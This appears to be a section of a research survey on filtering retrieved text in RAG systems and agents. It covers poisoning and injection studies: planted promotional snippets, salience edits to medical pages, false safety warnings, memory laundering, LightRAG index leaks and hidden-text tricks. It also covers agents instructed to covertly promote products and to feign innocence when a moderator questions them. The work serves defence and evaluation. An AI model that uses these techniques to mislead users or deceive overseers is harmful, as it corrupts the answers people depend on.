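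Toxicity classifiers' errors affect some groups more than others. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite later research showing that it disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content, African-American English and slurs that communities had reclaimed. Jigsaw didn't document the process well enough for outsiders to tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments caused this. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) describes the same over-reliance on particular words in toxicity classifiers generally.

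In a retrieval system, these mistakes can be hard to notice. If the filter removes a survivor's testimony or a court judgment that quotes racist threats, the model answers from whatever is left, and the user may never learn that a better source existed. A user whose question is blocked knows that it was blocked and can rephrase it.

Leaving abusive text in the context can also make answers worse. Yang and colleagues point out that a toxic passage may make the model refuse a reasonable question or repeat the abuse. An operator could compromise by ranking borderline passages lower and removing only the worst, as ShieldRAG does. On all seven datasets, ShieldRAG's recall with the top five documents stayed within about two percentage points of the level without an attack, which suggests that it removed few correct documents. However, the researchers did not specifically test harmless pages about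 sensitive subjects.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that future classifiers consider who is speaking, who the target is and what came before. For retrieved text, the user's question also matters. A page of wartime propaganda may be what a historian asked for but useless to someone looking for song lyrics. Perspective can't make this distinction because it scores only the text, and ShieldRAG uses the query to judge relevance but not safety.

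## How can polite, harmless-looking text mislead a model?

Polite text can mislead a model by advertising something, giving only part of an answer, changing a fact or inventing a reason to refuse. None of this requires an insult, and most of it works without an instruction to the model, so a passage can get past keyword, toxicity and injection filters and still leave the user with a wrong answer.

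### Covert promotion

Covert promotion is advertising that looks like ordinary information. In the washing-machine thread, a commenter might write that her sister had the same leak and that a certain repair company fixed it within the hour. A keyword filter would catch this only if the operator had listed the company's name. Toxicity and injection classifiers would miss it because the story contains no abuse or instructions.

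Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORY Wins All*, measured how much an injection filter depends on the text containing an instruction. They wrote 7,000 social-media comments that took sides on brands, celebrity rumours, political issues and election candidates, and ran them through the filter, which uses a language model. When they added an instruction telling the agent to remember the opinion, the filter flagged all 7,000 comments. Without the instruction, it flagged seven, all about sensitive subjects such as the death penalty.

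The comments got past the filter, but that alone did not make them effective. The researchers wanted an agent to save the opinions in its memory and repeat them later. When an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash summarised the feed in the ordinary way, the planted comments got lost among the genuine ones. Only 3% to 22% of its later answers took the planted side, depending on the subject, which on average was no more than with a clean memory. When the user had also installed a malicious add-on that picked out the planted comments and saved them, the share rose to at least 98%. Seo and colleagues therefore propose screening what enters the memory.

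### Partial answers and misplaced emphasis

A true but partial answer does harm when it replaces a fuller one. Suppose the retriever keeps five passages about the leak, and all five say in different words that the door seal may have worn out. The user never learns that the drain filter may be blocked. Every passage is true, relevant and polite, so none of the three filters flags them.

Harmless-looking text can also mislead a model on matters of opinion. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) studied factually correct passages that all favour one side of an open question and crowd out the other side during retrieval. A fact-checker would find no false claims in them. For a question such as whether a country should tighten its carbon rules, there is also no reference answer to compare the model's answer with.

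An attacker can mislead a model by changing which true statements stand out. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A user asks what reverses the active ingredient of Pradaxa, an anticoagulant, and the correct answer is idarucizumab. The attacker edits a page so that it opens with the true statement that vitamin K counteracts warfarin, a different anticoagulant, and moves idarucizumab further down. The agent confuses the two medicines and answers "vitamin K".

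They tested such edits on 144 finance and medicine questions that each required several searches. An agent running GPT-5.1 answered all of them correctly from the original documents. After the edits, it searched for the wrong thing on 120 questions (83.3%) and gave a different final answer on 91 (63.2%). An injection detector prevented one of the 120 errors. A groundedness check, which tests whether the documents support each claim, made almost no difference because the edited documents did support the claims.

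These conditions are demanding for the agent because an automated process revised each document up to six times against that same agent, and the main test guaranteed that the agent would retrieve the edited version. With an ordinary retriever that returned three documents, the rate of wrong searches fell to 75%. When Zhou and colleagues reused the documents unchanged on four other models, the rate was between 48% and 68%.

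### Small factual changes

Someone who wants to mislead a model can also change a single number or date. The wording gives no sign of the error, as with the wrong valve setting in the washing-machine thread. A keyword filter would catch the error only if the wrong value were on its list, and the other two filters don't check facts. Even if the system compares the passage with others and finds that they disagree, it must still decide which one to rely on.

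A model's own knowledge gives some protection against misleading text. Seo and colleagues planted memories that supported 200 well-known conspiracy claims about historical events, and 28% of the agent's answers agreed with the claims. When the researchers replaced the familiar names with invented ones, the figure rose to 63%. People often use retrieval for things a model can't already know, such as recent news or the settings of a particular machine, so this protection is weakest where the system relies most on its documents.

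### False safety warnings

A document can also stop a model from answering. It might claim that the other sources are dangerous or unreliable and that the responsible course is to refuse. The user sees only a cautious refusal and may assume that the system found nothing useful.

Some false warnings tell the model to refuse, and an injection classifier could detect that instruction. Others only describe a danger and leave the model to conclude that it should refuse. A toxicity classifier finds no abuse in either kind. A keyword filter could look for the word "warning", but it would also remove the safety pages of repair manuals.

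*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) reports tests of several defences against documents that provoke safety refusals. None gave strong and consistent protection across its datasets. Filters that checked every retrieved passage sometimes removed useful passages and kept the document that provoked the refusal. This left the model with even less to answer from, which could make the attack more successful than it was with no filter.

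### The SafeRAG benchmark

In January 2025, Liang, Niu and colleagues published *SafeRAG*, a benchmark built around harmless-looking text. They argue that older test attacks had become too easy to defend against, because filters removed irrelevant passages, models recognised abusive ones, and blunt refusal messages often had no effect.

They collected articles that a Chinese news site had published in August and September 2024 on politics, finance, technology, culture and military affairs. For each article, DeepSeek's language model wrote a question that needed several facts to answer and picked out eight supporting sentences. The researchers checked 110 of these sets and kept 100. They then created four kinds of attack text:

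- "Silver noise" repeats part of the answer. The researchers found the one fact closest to the question and had DeepSeek write ten variations on it.
- "Inter-context conflict" contradicts a supporting sentence. Annotators made small changes by hand, such as turning a 61% chance of an interest-rate cut into 69%.
- A "soft ad" works a product into a supporting sentence, for example by crediting the interest-rate forecast to a finance app.
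- "White denial of service" is a false safety warning. It claims that the retrieved evidence is distorted and tells the model to refuse.

The paper lists soft ads under "toxicity", although they are not abusive.

Liang and colleagues tested 14 components of RAG systems: four retrievers, two filters and eight answering models. In the default setting, planted text made up three of the six passages in the silver-noise test and one of the two passages in the others. They added it to the document collection, the retrieved passages or the passages left after filtering. Text added later did more damage because fewer components could exclude it. The retrievers left out about half the silver noise added to the collection.

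To score retrieval, they combined the share of genuine passages that the system found with the share of planted passages that it avoided:

retrieval accuracy = ( recall of genuine passages + 1 − recall of planted passages ) / 2

If a retriever returns six of eight genuine passages and two of ten planted ones, its retrieval accuracy is (0.75 + 1 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.775. This measure needs some care, because a retriever that returns either nothing or everything scores 0.5.

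The retrievers had different weaknesses. One that combined word matching with embeddings and then reranked the results handled silver noise best, apparently because it selected varied passages over near-copies, but it was more vulnerable than others to conflicting facts. A purely embedding-based retriever handled silver noise worst and also tended to retrieve false warnings.

#### What the two filters removed

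One filter was a language model that was given the question and the retrieved passages and told to remove only passages that didn't help at all in answering. It was generally ineffective against soft ads and false warnings, with results close to those without a filter. This follows from its instructions. The sentence that credits a forecast to a finance app still contains the forecast, so it helps answer the question, and the false warning looks relevant because it includes the user's question.

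The other filter, a compressor, summarised the passages and kept only what seemed useful for the answer. It dropped many of the soft ads and warnings because the answer didn't need them. But it also dropped details, which lowered scores on silver noise and conflicting facts. A system using it would be better protected against advertising but would lose some true information from every answer.

#### How the answering models did

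The table shows attack success rates, calculated from the failure rates Liang and colleagues published. They counted an attack as successful when its key content, such as the product's name, appeared in the answer. For soft ads and false warnings, this count matched human judgement every time.

| Answering model | Conflicting fact | Soft ad | False safety warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 31% | 62% | 83% |
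| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 71% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 63% | 72% |
| Qwen 7B | 25% | 53% | 43% |
| Qwen 14B | 35% | 62% | 71% |
| Baichuan 13B | 13% | 41% | 0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 45% | 73% | 0% |

Silver noise contains no false content to look for, so it has no success rate. The researchers turned the genuine facts and some altered versions into multiple-choice options, and measured how well an evaluator could sort them using only the model's answer. Scores ranged from 0.07 for Baichuan to 0.12 for GPT-4o, out of 1. A low score means the answer left out most of the facts. Scores fell as the proportion of noise rose.

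Liang and colleagues conclude that smaller models are safer than stronger ones. Their evidence comes mostly from the false warnings, which Baichuan and ChatGLM never obeyed. Perhaps these models were worse at following instructions of any kind. ChatGLM, the smallest model in the test, was also the most likely to repeat a soft ad or a conflicting fact.

The models tested in SafeRAG all date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may resist these particular attacks better or worse. The test also put far more planted text into the context than most attackers could, and used only 100 questions in one language. None of the 14 components was a toxicity or injection classifier, so SafeRAG is good evidence that relevance filters let these attacks through, but it doesn't show how often the other filters would. Tests on GPT-5.1 by Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer models still have the general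 problem.

### Planted posts in research reports

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested covert promotion in a setting closer to real use. A deep-research agent breaks a question into many web searches and writes a long report with citations. Running so many searches might dilute the influence of any single page.

The researchers asked three open systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling a broadband contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post. The systems also repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. In one product comparison, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions.

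They then chose the user-written page that each system retrieved most often for each topic. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to that page's snippet, without changing anything on the live web. If a search did not return the page, the agent never saw the planted text.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
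| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited it | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs where the search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but its detailed results show that this range covers only the runs where the altered page came up. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the invented product.

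Giving the agents more genuine text helped a little. In another test, Zhang and colleagues altered up to three pages per topic and added about 130 words to the end of each full Reddit thread. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports still named the product. None of the systems filtered out individual comments within a page.

The attack's success also varied with the subject. STORM named an invented roadside-assistance service every time its search returned the altered page, but it never named an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect the model was more sceptical about cryptocurrencies. In a separate test of 460 questions based on real posts about medical supplements, 10% of Co-STORM's reports named a compound that doesn't exist. Moderators of supplement forums had already told the researchers they were seeing such attacks.

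All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current products. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false information on the web, but they did examine the sources that two of these agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations by Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 citations by OpenAI Deep Research. If citations reflect what the agents read, OpenAI's would be much harder to reach through such pages.

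### Why a fluency check points the wrong way

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. Some older poisoning attacks used automatically optimised strings that looked like gibberish. Gibberish has high perplexity, so blocking high-perplexity text became a standard defence.

Zhang and colleagues compared 300 ordinary snippets with 300 snippets of similar length that contained planted text. The planted snippets were easier for GPT-2, an early language model, to predict, averaging 3.29 on a perplexity measure compared with 3.51 for the ordinary ones. A model had written the planted text in smooth prose, while real forum users make typos, use slang and change the subject. A filter that blocked text with high perplexity would therefore remove genuine posts first.

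The AUROC was 0.675 for this measure, and 0.615 and 0.650 for two related ones. These figures appear to treat low perplexity as the sign of an attack, because the planted text scored lower. A filter that flagged high perplexity would rank the same snippets in the opposite order, giving an AUROC of 0.325, which is worse than guessing. A filter that blocked fluent text instead would pick out the planted snippet in only about two of every three random pairs of planted and ordinary snippets, and many of its false alarms would be the best-written posts in the collection.

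The researchers tried two other defences. Blocking eight user-content sites stopped the attack but left Co-STORM with fewer sources. An automated grader's average score for report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although Zhang and colleagues think the grader is insensitive to the loss of first-hand experience. They also checked the finished reports for signs of poisoning. The poisoned reports closely resembled clean reports on the same questions, more closely than clean reports on different questions resembled each other. That is unsurprising, and comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer test. Still, this kind of check has very little to detect when a poisoned report differs by only one friendly recommendation.

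### Tone, truth and effect

A system can judge a passage's tone, its truth or its intended effect on the model, and these judgements often conflict. The examples below could all come from the washing-machine thread.

| Passage | Tone | Truth | Likely effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult followed by the right valve setting | Abusive | True | Helps the user |
| A repair company's owner posing as a happy customer | Friendly | False about who is speaking | Presents an advertisement as independent advice |
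| Five versions of the same point about the door seal | Neutral | True | Hides other causes |
| The wrong valve setting | Neutral | False | Makes the answer wrong |
| A false warning that the other advice is dangerous | Concerned | False | Makes the model refuse |
| A genuine recall notice for the machine | Urgent | True | Rightly stops the user from attempting a repair |

A toxicity classifier measures only tone, so it would remove the first passage and keep the rest. A perfect fact-checker would catch the false statements but keep the five repetitive passages. The false warning and the recall notice both discourage a repair, so a filter has to check whether the danger is real to tell them apart.

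An injection classifier judges only one kind of intended effect, whether the text is meant to give the model orders. A broader check would assess what the passage would lead the model to do if the model trusted it, and whether that would serve the user's request. Ghadamyari and Habibi's question about engineered passages comes close to this check and worked well on synthetic clickbait.

Intended effect is also the hardest of the three to judge. The wrong valve setting could be sabotage or a typing error, and the sentence doesn't show which. The harm to the user is the same either way, so a filter does better to judge the text by the effect it would have than to guess the writer's motives.

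### Persuasion, advertising and opinion

Much legitimate writing tries to influence its readers, including restaurant reviews, newspaper columns, campaign pages and manufacturers' websites. This is a serious objection to judging text by its effect. Someone preparing for a debate may want the strongest one-sided case available. Many companies also rewrite their pages so that AI systems are more likely to cite them (generative engine optimisation), and sometimes this just makes the pages clearer. A gate that blocked all text meant to influence readers would remove much of the web and give its operator great power over what users may read.

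Readers often can't tell from the text alone whether a recommendation is honest. A delighted customer and a restaurant's owner might post the same sentence, so a reader would need to know who wrote it and whether anyone paid for it. *CHASM* (2026), a study of covert advertising on Chinese social media, instructs its human annotators to look at a post's images and comments as well as its text, and not to mistake ordinary posts about daily life for advertising. Checking facts isn't enough either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that advertising inside chatbots' own answers can steer users towards a product without containing anything inaccurate.

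It is more practical to look for things that honest persuasion doesn't need, such as telling the model to ignore other sources or inventing an endorsement. One of SafeRAG's soft ads claimed that the government had promoted a health website, which is deceptive even if the site is good. These signs are not conclusive, since a whistleblower may have good reasons to hide her identity and a genuine expert may say that all the other sources are wrong.

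A gate can also admit an opinion without letting the model present it as fact. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Co-STORM's report called an invented restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the altered Reddit page. If the report had said that one anonymous comment recommended the restaurant, the user could have judged how much to trust that comment. The report would still include a fake restaurant, but attributing opinions would preserve useful advice from honest customers whom the filter can't tell apart from dishonest ones.

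One-sidedness needs a different remedy because the fault may lie in the selection of documents rather than in any one of them. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 210 controversial questions after adding true documents that argued for one side. They averaged the answers' scores, counting +1 for supporting a position, −1 for opposing it and 0 for neutrality. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the material on a topic, all four models' answers shifted towards the favoured side. The researchers stress that the harm comes from a system that consistently presents one side, not from a single supportive answer.

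Their proposed defence gives the model two supporting passages, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and tells it to avoid bias. This brought the average closer to zero without anyone having to judge whether a writer was acting in bad faith. But a fixed quota suits only open questions. One of Wu and Saxena's examples of a biased answer concerns the safety of the HPV vaccine, which large clinical trials support. Giving the model equal numbers of passages for and against the vaccine would itself mislead the user, so someone still has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides.

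## What is missed when text is checked in one unit and at one moment?

A filter that checks text only in units of one size misses faults that show only in larger or smaller units. If it runs at only one moment, it also misses text that reaches the model later or by another route. In the washing-machine thread, checking each reply separately can't reveal that three accounts are recommending the same repair company, and checking search results doesn't cover the note that the agent saved last week.

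### From a phrase to a whole page

A keyword filter works on phrases, so it ignores the surrounding words that distinguish a repair manual from an attack.

A passage contains more context, but its boundaries are set by word count. With the 512-word passages and 128-word overlaps that Ghadamyari and Habibi used, any stretch of up to 128 words appears whole in at least one passage, but a longer stretch may not. Suppose a forum reply quotes a dangerous repair tip and explains 400 words later why nobody should follow it. The retriever may fetch the passage with the tip but not the explanation. Even if a filter had correctly approved the whole page, that approval would not hold for the passage the model received.

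Whole pages also mix the work of many writers. In the full Reddit threads that Zhang and colleagues altered, the promotion was a short addition after the genuine comments. A single score for the whole thread mostly reflects those comments, and if the filter blocks the thread, it removes them too. The result can also depend on whether the filter is given the page's HTML or its plain text.

### Several pages at once

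Some faults appear only when documents are checked together, as with the five true passages that all blame the door seal. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis (He, 2026), reviews defences that work on the whole set of retrieved documents. One divides the documents into groups, has the model answer from each group and combines the answers, so that a few planted documents can't decide the result. Another removes one document at a time and flags any whose removal changes the answer.

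Grouping works only while most of the groups are free of planted text. In the thesis's experiments, five planted passages per question supplied about 42% of the references in the answers, and nothing stops an attacker from planting more. Removing one document at a time can miss a pair of planted documents that make the same claim, since either is enough to keep the answer wrong. It can also flag an honest document that is the only one with the right answer.

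A set of search results doesn't exist until someone asks a question, so the system can't run these checks in advance and has to repeat them for every query.

### The author's other posts

A friendly recommendation may look quite different if the account's previous twenty were all for the same company. In *Moltbook Moderation*, Al-Lawati, Tripto and colleagues (2026) studied hidden motives on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment.

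To find out what motives occur there, they had GPT-5-mini label posts in two stages. It first labelled each post or comment using only the text, the thread and a description of the community. It then read an author's whole history in that community, in order, and grouped the posts by apparent purpose. The prompt described a friendly warm-up followed by a change of agenda as a strong sign of manipulation, a pattern that no single post could show. People checked a sample of the labels at both stages.

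Al-Lawati and colleagues used these labels to list motives. In their experiments, they compared judging a post alone with judging it after asking the author up to three questions. They did not measure whether the author's history made the labels more accurate, and they left building a moderator that uses this history to future work.

For these experiments, GPT-5 wrote hidden instructions telling each agent to contribute honestly, promote a product covertly, push a political line, extract sensitive details or post spam. Three small open models played the agents. The moderator, called Bot-Mod, asked each agent an unexpected question about how it wrote the post, asked for checkable details, and made a confident claim about its aims for the agent to correct. For each possible motive, Bot-Mod calculated how likely the agent's answer would be if the agent had that motive, then shifted its estimate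 towards the motives that fitted best. It stopped early if it was nearly certain.

The table compares Bot-Mod with the same language model classifying only the post or comment. Bot-Mod's developers set its parameters using posts from the familiar communities but not the new ones.

| What the moderator read | Malicious agents caught, familiar communities | False-positive rate | Malicious agents caught, new communities | False-positive rate |
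|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 49.8% | 5.5% | 53.8% | 9.2% |
| The text and the author's answers | 67.2% | 9.1% | 58.3% | 7.0% |

Bot-Mod caught more partly because it flagged more readily in the familiar communities. With its threshold adjusted to give the same 5.5% false-positive rate, it caught 60.1%, still well above the result for the text alone. The questions helped more with comments than with posts. Comments were less than half as long, so they gave the moderator less information.

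More text did not always improve judgement. Giving the ordinary classifier the questions and answers raised its combined score for detecting malice and naming the motive from 0.60 to 0.67, but nearly tripled its false-positive rate to 15.8%. Another version, in which a language model read the conversation and gave a verdict, was easy to mislead. When the agents were told to act harmlessly if questioned, its detection rate in the familiar communities fell from 63.9% to 52.6%. Bot-Mod's rose slightly, to 70.6%, apparently because a sudden claim of innocence didn't resemble an honest contributor's answer.

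A gate can rarely question the author of retrieved text, such as a forum reply from 2019. The experiment is still relevant because it shows how often a language model can't determine a motive from the post alone. An author's history might supply some of the missing evidence, but many web pages have no named author, and an attacker can open a new account for each post. A long record of honest posts can also make a dishonest one look safe.

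### Documents that leave copies in the index

A filter can exclude a document but still let its contents through. The thesis by He found this in LightRAG, an open-source RAG system that builds a graph from its documents. During indexing, a language model reads each passage, picks out entities such as companies or regulations, and writes descriptions of them and of the relations between them. LightRAG merges these descriptions across documents and, when a user asks a question, adds the relevant ones to the context alongside ordinary passages. A forum reply praising a repair company could therefore enter the context directly or as part of a description of the company.

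The experiments used official guidance on UK building regulations, where a wrong number could make a staircase or a roof edge unsafe. The index held 850 passages, and the test had 150 questions. In the main test of defences, the planted documents targeted 72 of the questions and claimed that a different requirement applied. The thesis tested three checks, separately and together:

- A retrieval filter ranked passages partly by whether they came from documents on an official list, and planted passages fell too low to enter the context.
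- A graph check removed relations whose numbers contradicted a table of official values.
- A citation check tested whether the cited evidence supported each sentence of the answer. If it did not, the system gave a cautious reply telling the user to consult the original document.

The table shows the results for the 72 targeted questions, each asked three times. A refusal counts as an incorrect answer.

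| Defence | Unit | Moment | ASR | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Retrieval filter | Passage | Before the answer | 2.3% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Graph check | Relation | Before the answer | 16.7% | 44.9% | 0% |
| Citation check | Answer sentence | After the answer | 4.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% |

The graph check made no measurable difference. The planted text consisted mostly of claims about when a rule applied, so there was often no wrong number to compare with the table. The planted passages also still reached the model by the ordinary route.

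The retrieval filter was by far the most useful of the three checks. In one test with all three switched on, none of the 2,876 passages that entered the context came from the 360 planted documents. The filter excluded those documents because they were not on the official list, without judging their content, and a system that searches the open web has no such list.

Even with the retrieval filter, five of the 216 answers gave the attacker's value, and none of the five cited a planted passage. The thesis reports that in two similar cases from a repeat of the experiment, the full context for all six samples contained the false claim in the entity and relation descriptions but not in any of the passages.

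A second experiment tested the same route with a genuine document, a 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance. Twenty questions depended on it.

| Status of the amendment | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Not in the index | 3 |
| In the index but not on the official list | 17 |
| In the index and on the official list | 16 |

The filter kept the unlisted amendment's passages out of the context, but the system answered as well as it did when the amendment was on the list. Sixteen of the questions involved wording distinctive enough to trace. For 14 of them, that wording reached the model through the descriptions and never appeared in the passages.

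In this case the leak helped the user, but an attacker who plants a document can exploit it too. LightRAG's descriptions don't record which document they came from, so a filter based on source can't remove them. Deleting a bad document later doesn't remove them either, unless the system also rebuilds everything it derived from that document. The thesis recommends that organisations decide which documents to admit before they index anything.

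Checking a document on its own leaves out the user's question and the other documents that will appear beside it. A web page may also change after it passes the filter, and an agent that opens the live version will then read text that was never checked.

The thesis tested one version of LightRAG with one answering model, and a simpler RAG system has no graph for text to leak through. But many systems make other derived copies of the text they process, and an agent's saved summaries are among the most common.

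### When an agent summarises what it has read

An agent on a long task can't keep everything in its context, so it often saves a summary and discards the original. The summary may omit the words that a toxicity classifier would have recognised. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a hostile message can still affect later agents after a summary has removed its insults. The paper calls this effect "memory laundering".

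The researchers simulated short Reddit-style discussions, each starting from a real post about politics. The first agent replied to the post, and each later agent replied to the one before it. The researchers ran each discussion twice, instructing the first agent to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The starting post, the random seed and the neutral instructions to the later agents stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the later messages must have come from the first agent's behaviour.

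The main experiment had 200 such pairs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the messages and updated a running summary of fewer than 80 words after each one. Each later agent received the summary and the message it was replying to. Detoxify scored the summaries and messages for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.

Every summary passed, with mean toxicity of 0.085 in the hostile runs and 0.0007 in the neutral ones. But the messages that followed these summaries averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones. About one in 20 of the later messages in the hostile runs scored above 0.93, so a minority of openly hostile replies accounted for much of the difference.

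#### The sub-threshold propagation gap

To measure influence that a monitor would miss, Wang and colleagues define the sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG). It is the difference in toxicity between the hostile and neutral runs, counting only messages that follow a summary the monitor would pass:

SPG(τ) = E[ tox(*v*) | tox(*M*) < τ, hostile run ] − E[ tox(*v*) | tox(*M*) < τ, neutral run ]

Here *M* is the summary, *v* is the next message, tox is the Detoxify score and τ is the threshold. E means the average, and the conditions after the vertical line specify which messages it includes. With the threshold at 0.5:

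SPG(0.5) = 0.141 − 0.001 = 0.140

If the summaries carried no hidden influence and the runs were otherwise identical, the gap would be close to zero. But the later agents also saw the message they were replying to, which for the second agent in the chain was the hostile message itself. When the researchers hid that message and showed only the summary, the gap fell to 0.097. The summary therefore seems to have had an effect of its own, but a smaller one than the 0.140 gap suggests.

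The instructions for the summaries may also have contributed. Each summary was supposed to include the key points and tone of the discussion, so recording hostility was part of the task. An agent told to save only the facts from the washing-machine thread might pass on less of the quarrel.

#### Cleaning before or after the summary

The researchers then tried several defences in the same setting, all with a threshold of 0.5.

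| Defence | SPG |
|---|---|
| None | 0.140 |
| Rewrite a finished summary if it is toxic | 0.086 |
| Leave the summary unchanged after a toxic message | 0.103 |
| Redact a toxic message before storing or summarising it | 0.0004 |
| Rewrite a toxic message before storing or summarising it | 0.0006 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a system should clean text before summarising it, because the summary can hide the signs that a classifier needs. This is plausible, and redaction almost eliminated the gap. But redaction also removed the hostile message from the discussion, so the next agent saw neither the original nor a summary of it. Leaving the summary unchanged after a toxic message also keeps that message out of memory, at least as the paper defines the method, but the gap was still 0.103. This suggests that redaction worked partly because it hid the original message.

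The defence that rewrote finished summaries was supposed to act only on those that scored above 0.5, but no summary in the undefended runs did. It is unclear what the defence rewrote, or why the gap narrowed.

The paper also claims that at least 99% of the summaries would pass with a threshold as low as 0.03, but this doesn't fit the mean of 0.085 in the hostile runs. If 99% of those summaries scored below 0.03 and the rest just under 0.5, the mean would be at most about 0.035. A stricter threshold would probably have caught more summaries than the paper suggests.

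#### Other models and discussions

The effect was much smaller with Llama-3.1-8B. With no defence, the gap was 0.015 with a standard error of 0.008, so it may have been due to chance. The hostile first message still raised the average toxicity of later messages by 0.130, compared with 0.168 for GPT-4o-mini, but the SPG detected little of this increase. In discussions that branched into several threads, GPT-4o-mini's gap fell to 0.049.

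The best place to intervene also seemed to depend on the model. With Llama, rewriting toxic summaries reduced the gap to 0.003, and rewriting toxic messages before storage reduced it to 0.005. These figures are too close to show which was better, but early cleaning didn't have the large advantage it had with GPT-4o-mini.

The experiment relied only on Detoxify scores to determine whether a summary was safe, whether the next message was toxic and when a defence should act. Another classifier or a person might have found hostility in a summary that Detoxify passed, and in that case a better monitor might be enough. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the test with other classifiers and human judges. The experiment also used messages between agents, not retrieved web pages.

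The study is therefore good evidence that a summary can pass a toxicity filter and still influence what an agent writes, but weak evidence about how often this happens. A system that screens its memory would do better to check the source text as well, while that text is still available.

### After the model has answered

A check on the finished answer can catch the combined effect of everything the model read. But by then an agent may already have saved notes or used its tools, and blocking the answer does not undo either.

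Wang and colleagues tested an output filter on Llama's messages. It reduced the toxicity of the last message in the chain from 0.121 to 0.020, but the SPG barely changed, from 0.015 to 0.014. The original gap may have been due to chance, so we can learn little from this result about whether output filters leave hidden influence in memory. According to the paper's appendix, the filter replaced toxic messages before the system stored or summarised them, much like the redaction that nearly closed the gap for GPT-4o-mini. The two results may therefore differ more because of the models than because of when the text was checked.

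An output check can also rely on the same bad document that misled the model. The citation check that the thesis added to LightRAG compared each sentence with its cited evidence, so a false sentence copied from a planted passage could look well supported. Without the retrieval filter, the check's confidence had an AUROC of 0.21 for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so it was usually higher for the incorrect answer. With the filter, the AUROC was 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

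The check lowered the attack success rate mainly by refusing to answer. In the main test, it never found that the evidence contradicted a sentence. It withheld answers because it couldn't confirm them, including answers to questions that no one had attacked. On 78 such questions, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 15.4%. With all three checks on, the attack success rate was zero, but only 16.7% of answers to the attacked questions were correct, fewer than with no defence. The thesis by He therefore argues that researchers should always report refusals alongside attack success rates.

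An answer can also contain the right fact and still mislead. In another test, the thesis planted invented notices claiming that a 2026 amendment had changed an official value. One notice lowered the height of the guarding at roof edges from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. All six answers to that question presented the lower figure as the current rule. The scoring rule checked only for the official figure, so it marked all six correct even though they described that figure as out of date.

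## How far do the other partial defences go?

The other partial defences can remove most instructions aimed at a model if the attacker uses fixed wording, but several do much worse when the attacker adapts. Only checks on a document's source help much against false statements, and none of these defences is meant to catch abuse.

### Cleaning the page and asking for citations

HTML sanitisation removes the hidden parts of a page and leaves the visible text alone. Unicode normalisation standardises variant characters and, in the version tested here, also removes zero-width characters, which are invisible but can break up a word. Citation prompting applies later, when the model answers: the model must cite a retrieved passage in every sentence, and the system regenerates any sentence without a citation.

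Guo and Wei tested all three in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, their collection of social-web pages. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each hiding place. Every prompt, including those for the "no defence" column, included a warning not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

| Hiding place | No defence | Sanitisation | Normalisation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
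| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitisation and normalisation each worked against the tricks they were designed for but barely affected the others. Neither did much against tricks that used screen-reader labels.

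The paper gives no overall ASR for citation prompting alone, but the other results allow a rough estimate of its effect. Using the better of the two cleaning methods for each hiding place would leave an average ASR of about 10%. All three defences together left 4.7%, so citation prompting probably accounts for much of the difference.

Guo and Wei also sorted the attacks that still succeeded. Commands in the visible text made up 49% of them. Citation prompting was the best defence against these commands, lowering their success by 78%. Another 31% of the attacks used invisible or lookalike characters in code samples. In the remaining 20%, the user's own question resembled the injected task.

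An attacker who uses visible text therefore avoids both cleaning steps. Citation prompting makes it harder for the model to leave its task and follow a third party's instructions, but it doesn't test whether the cited passage is true. A model can cite the wrong valve setting as easily as the right one, just as Co-STORM cited the altered Reddit page.

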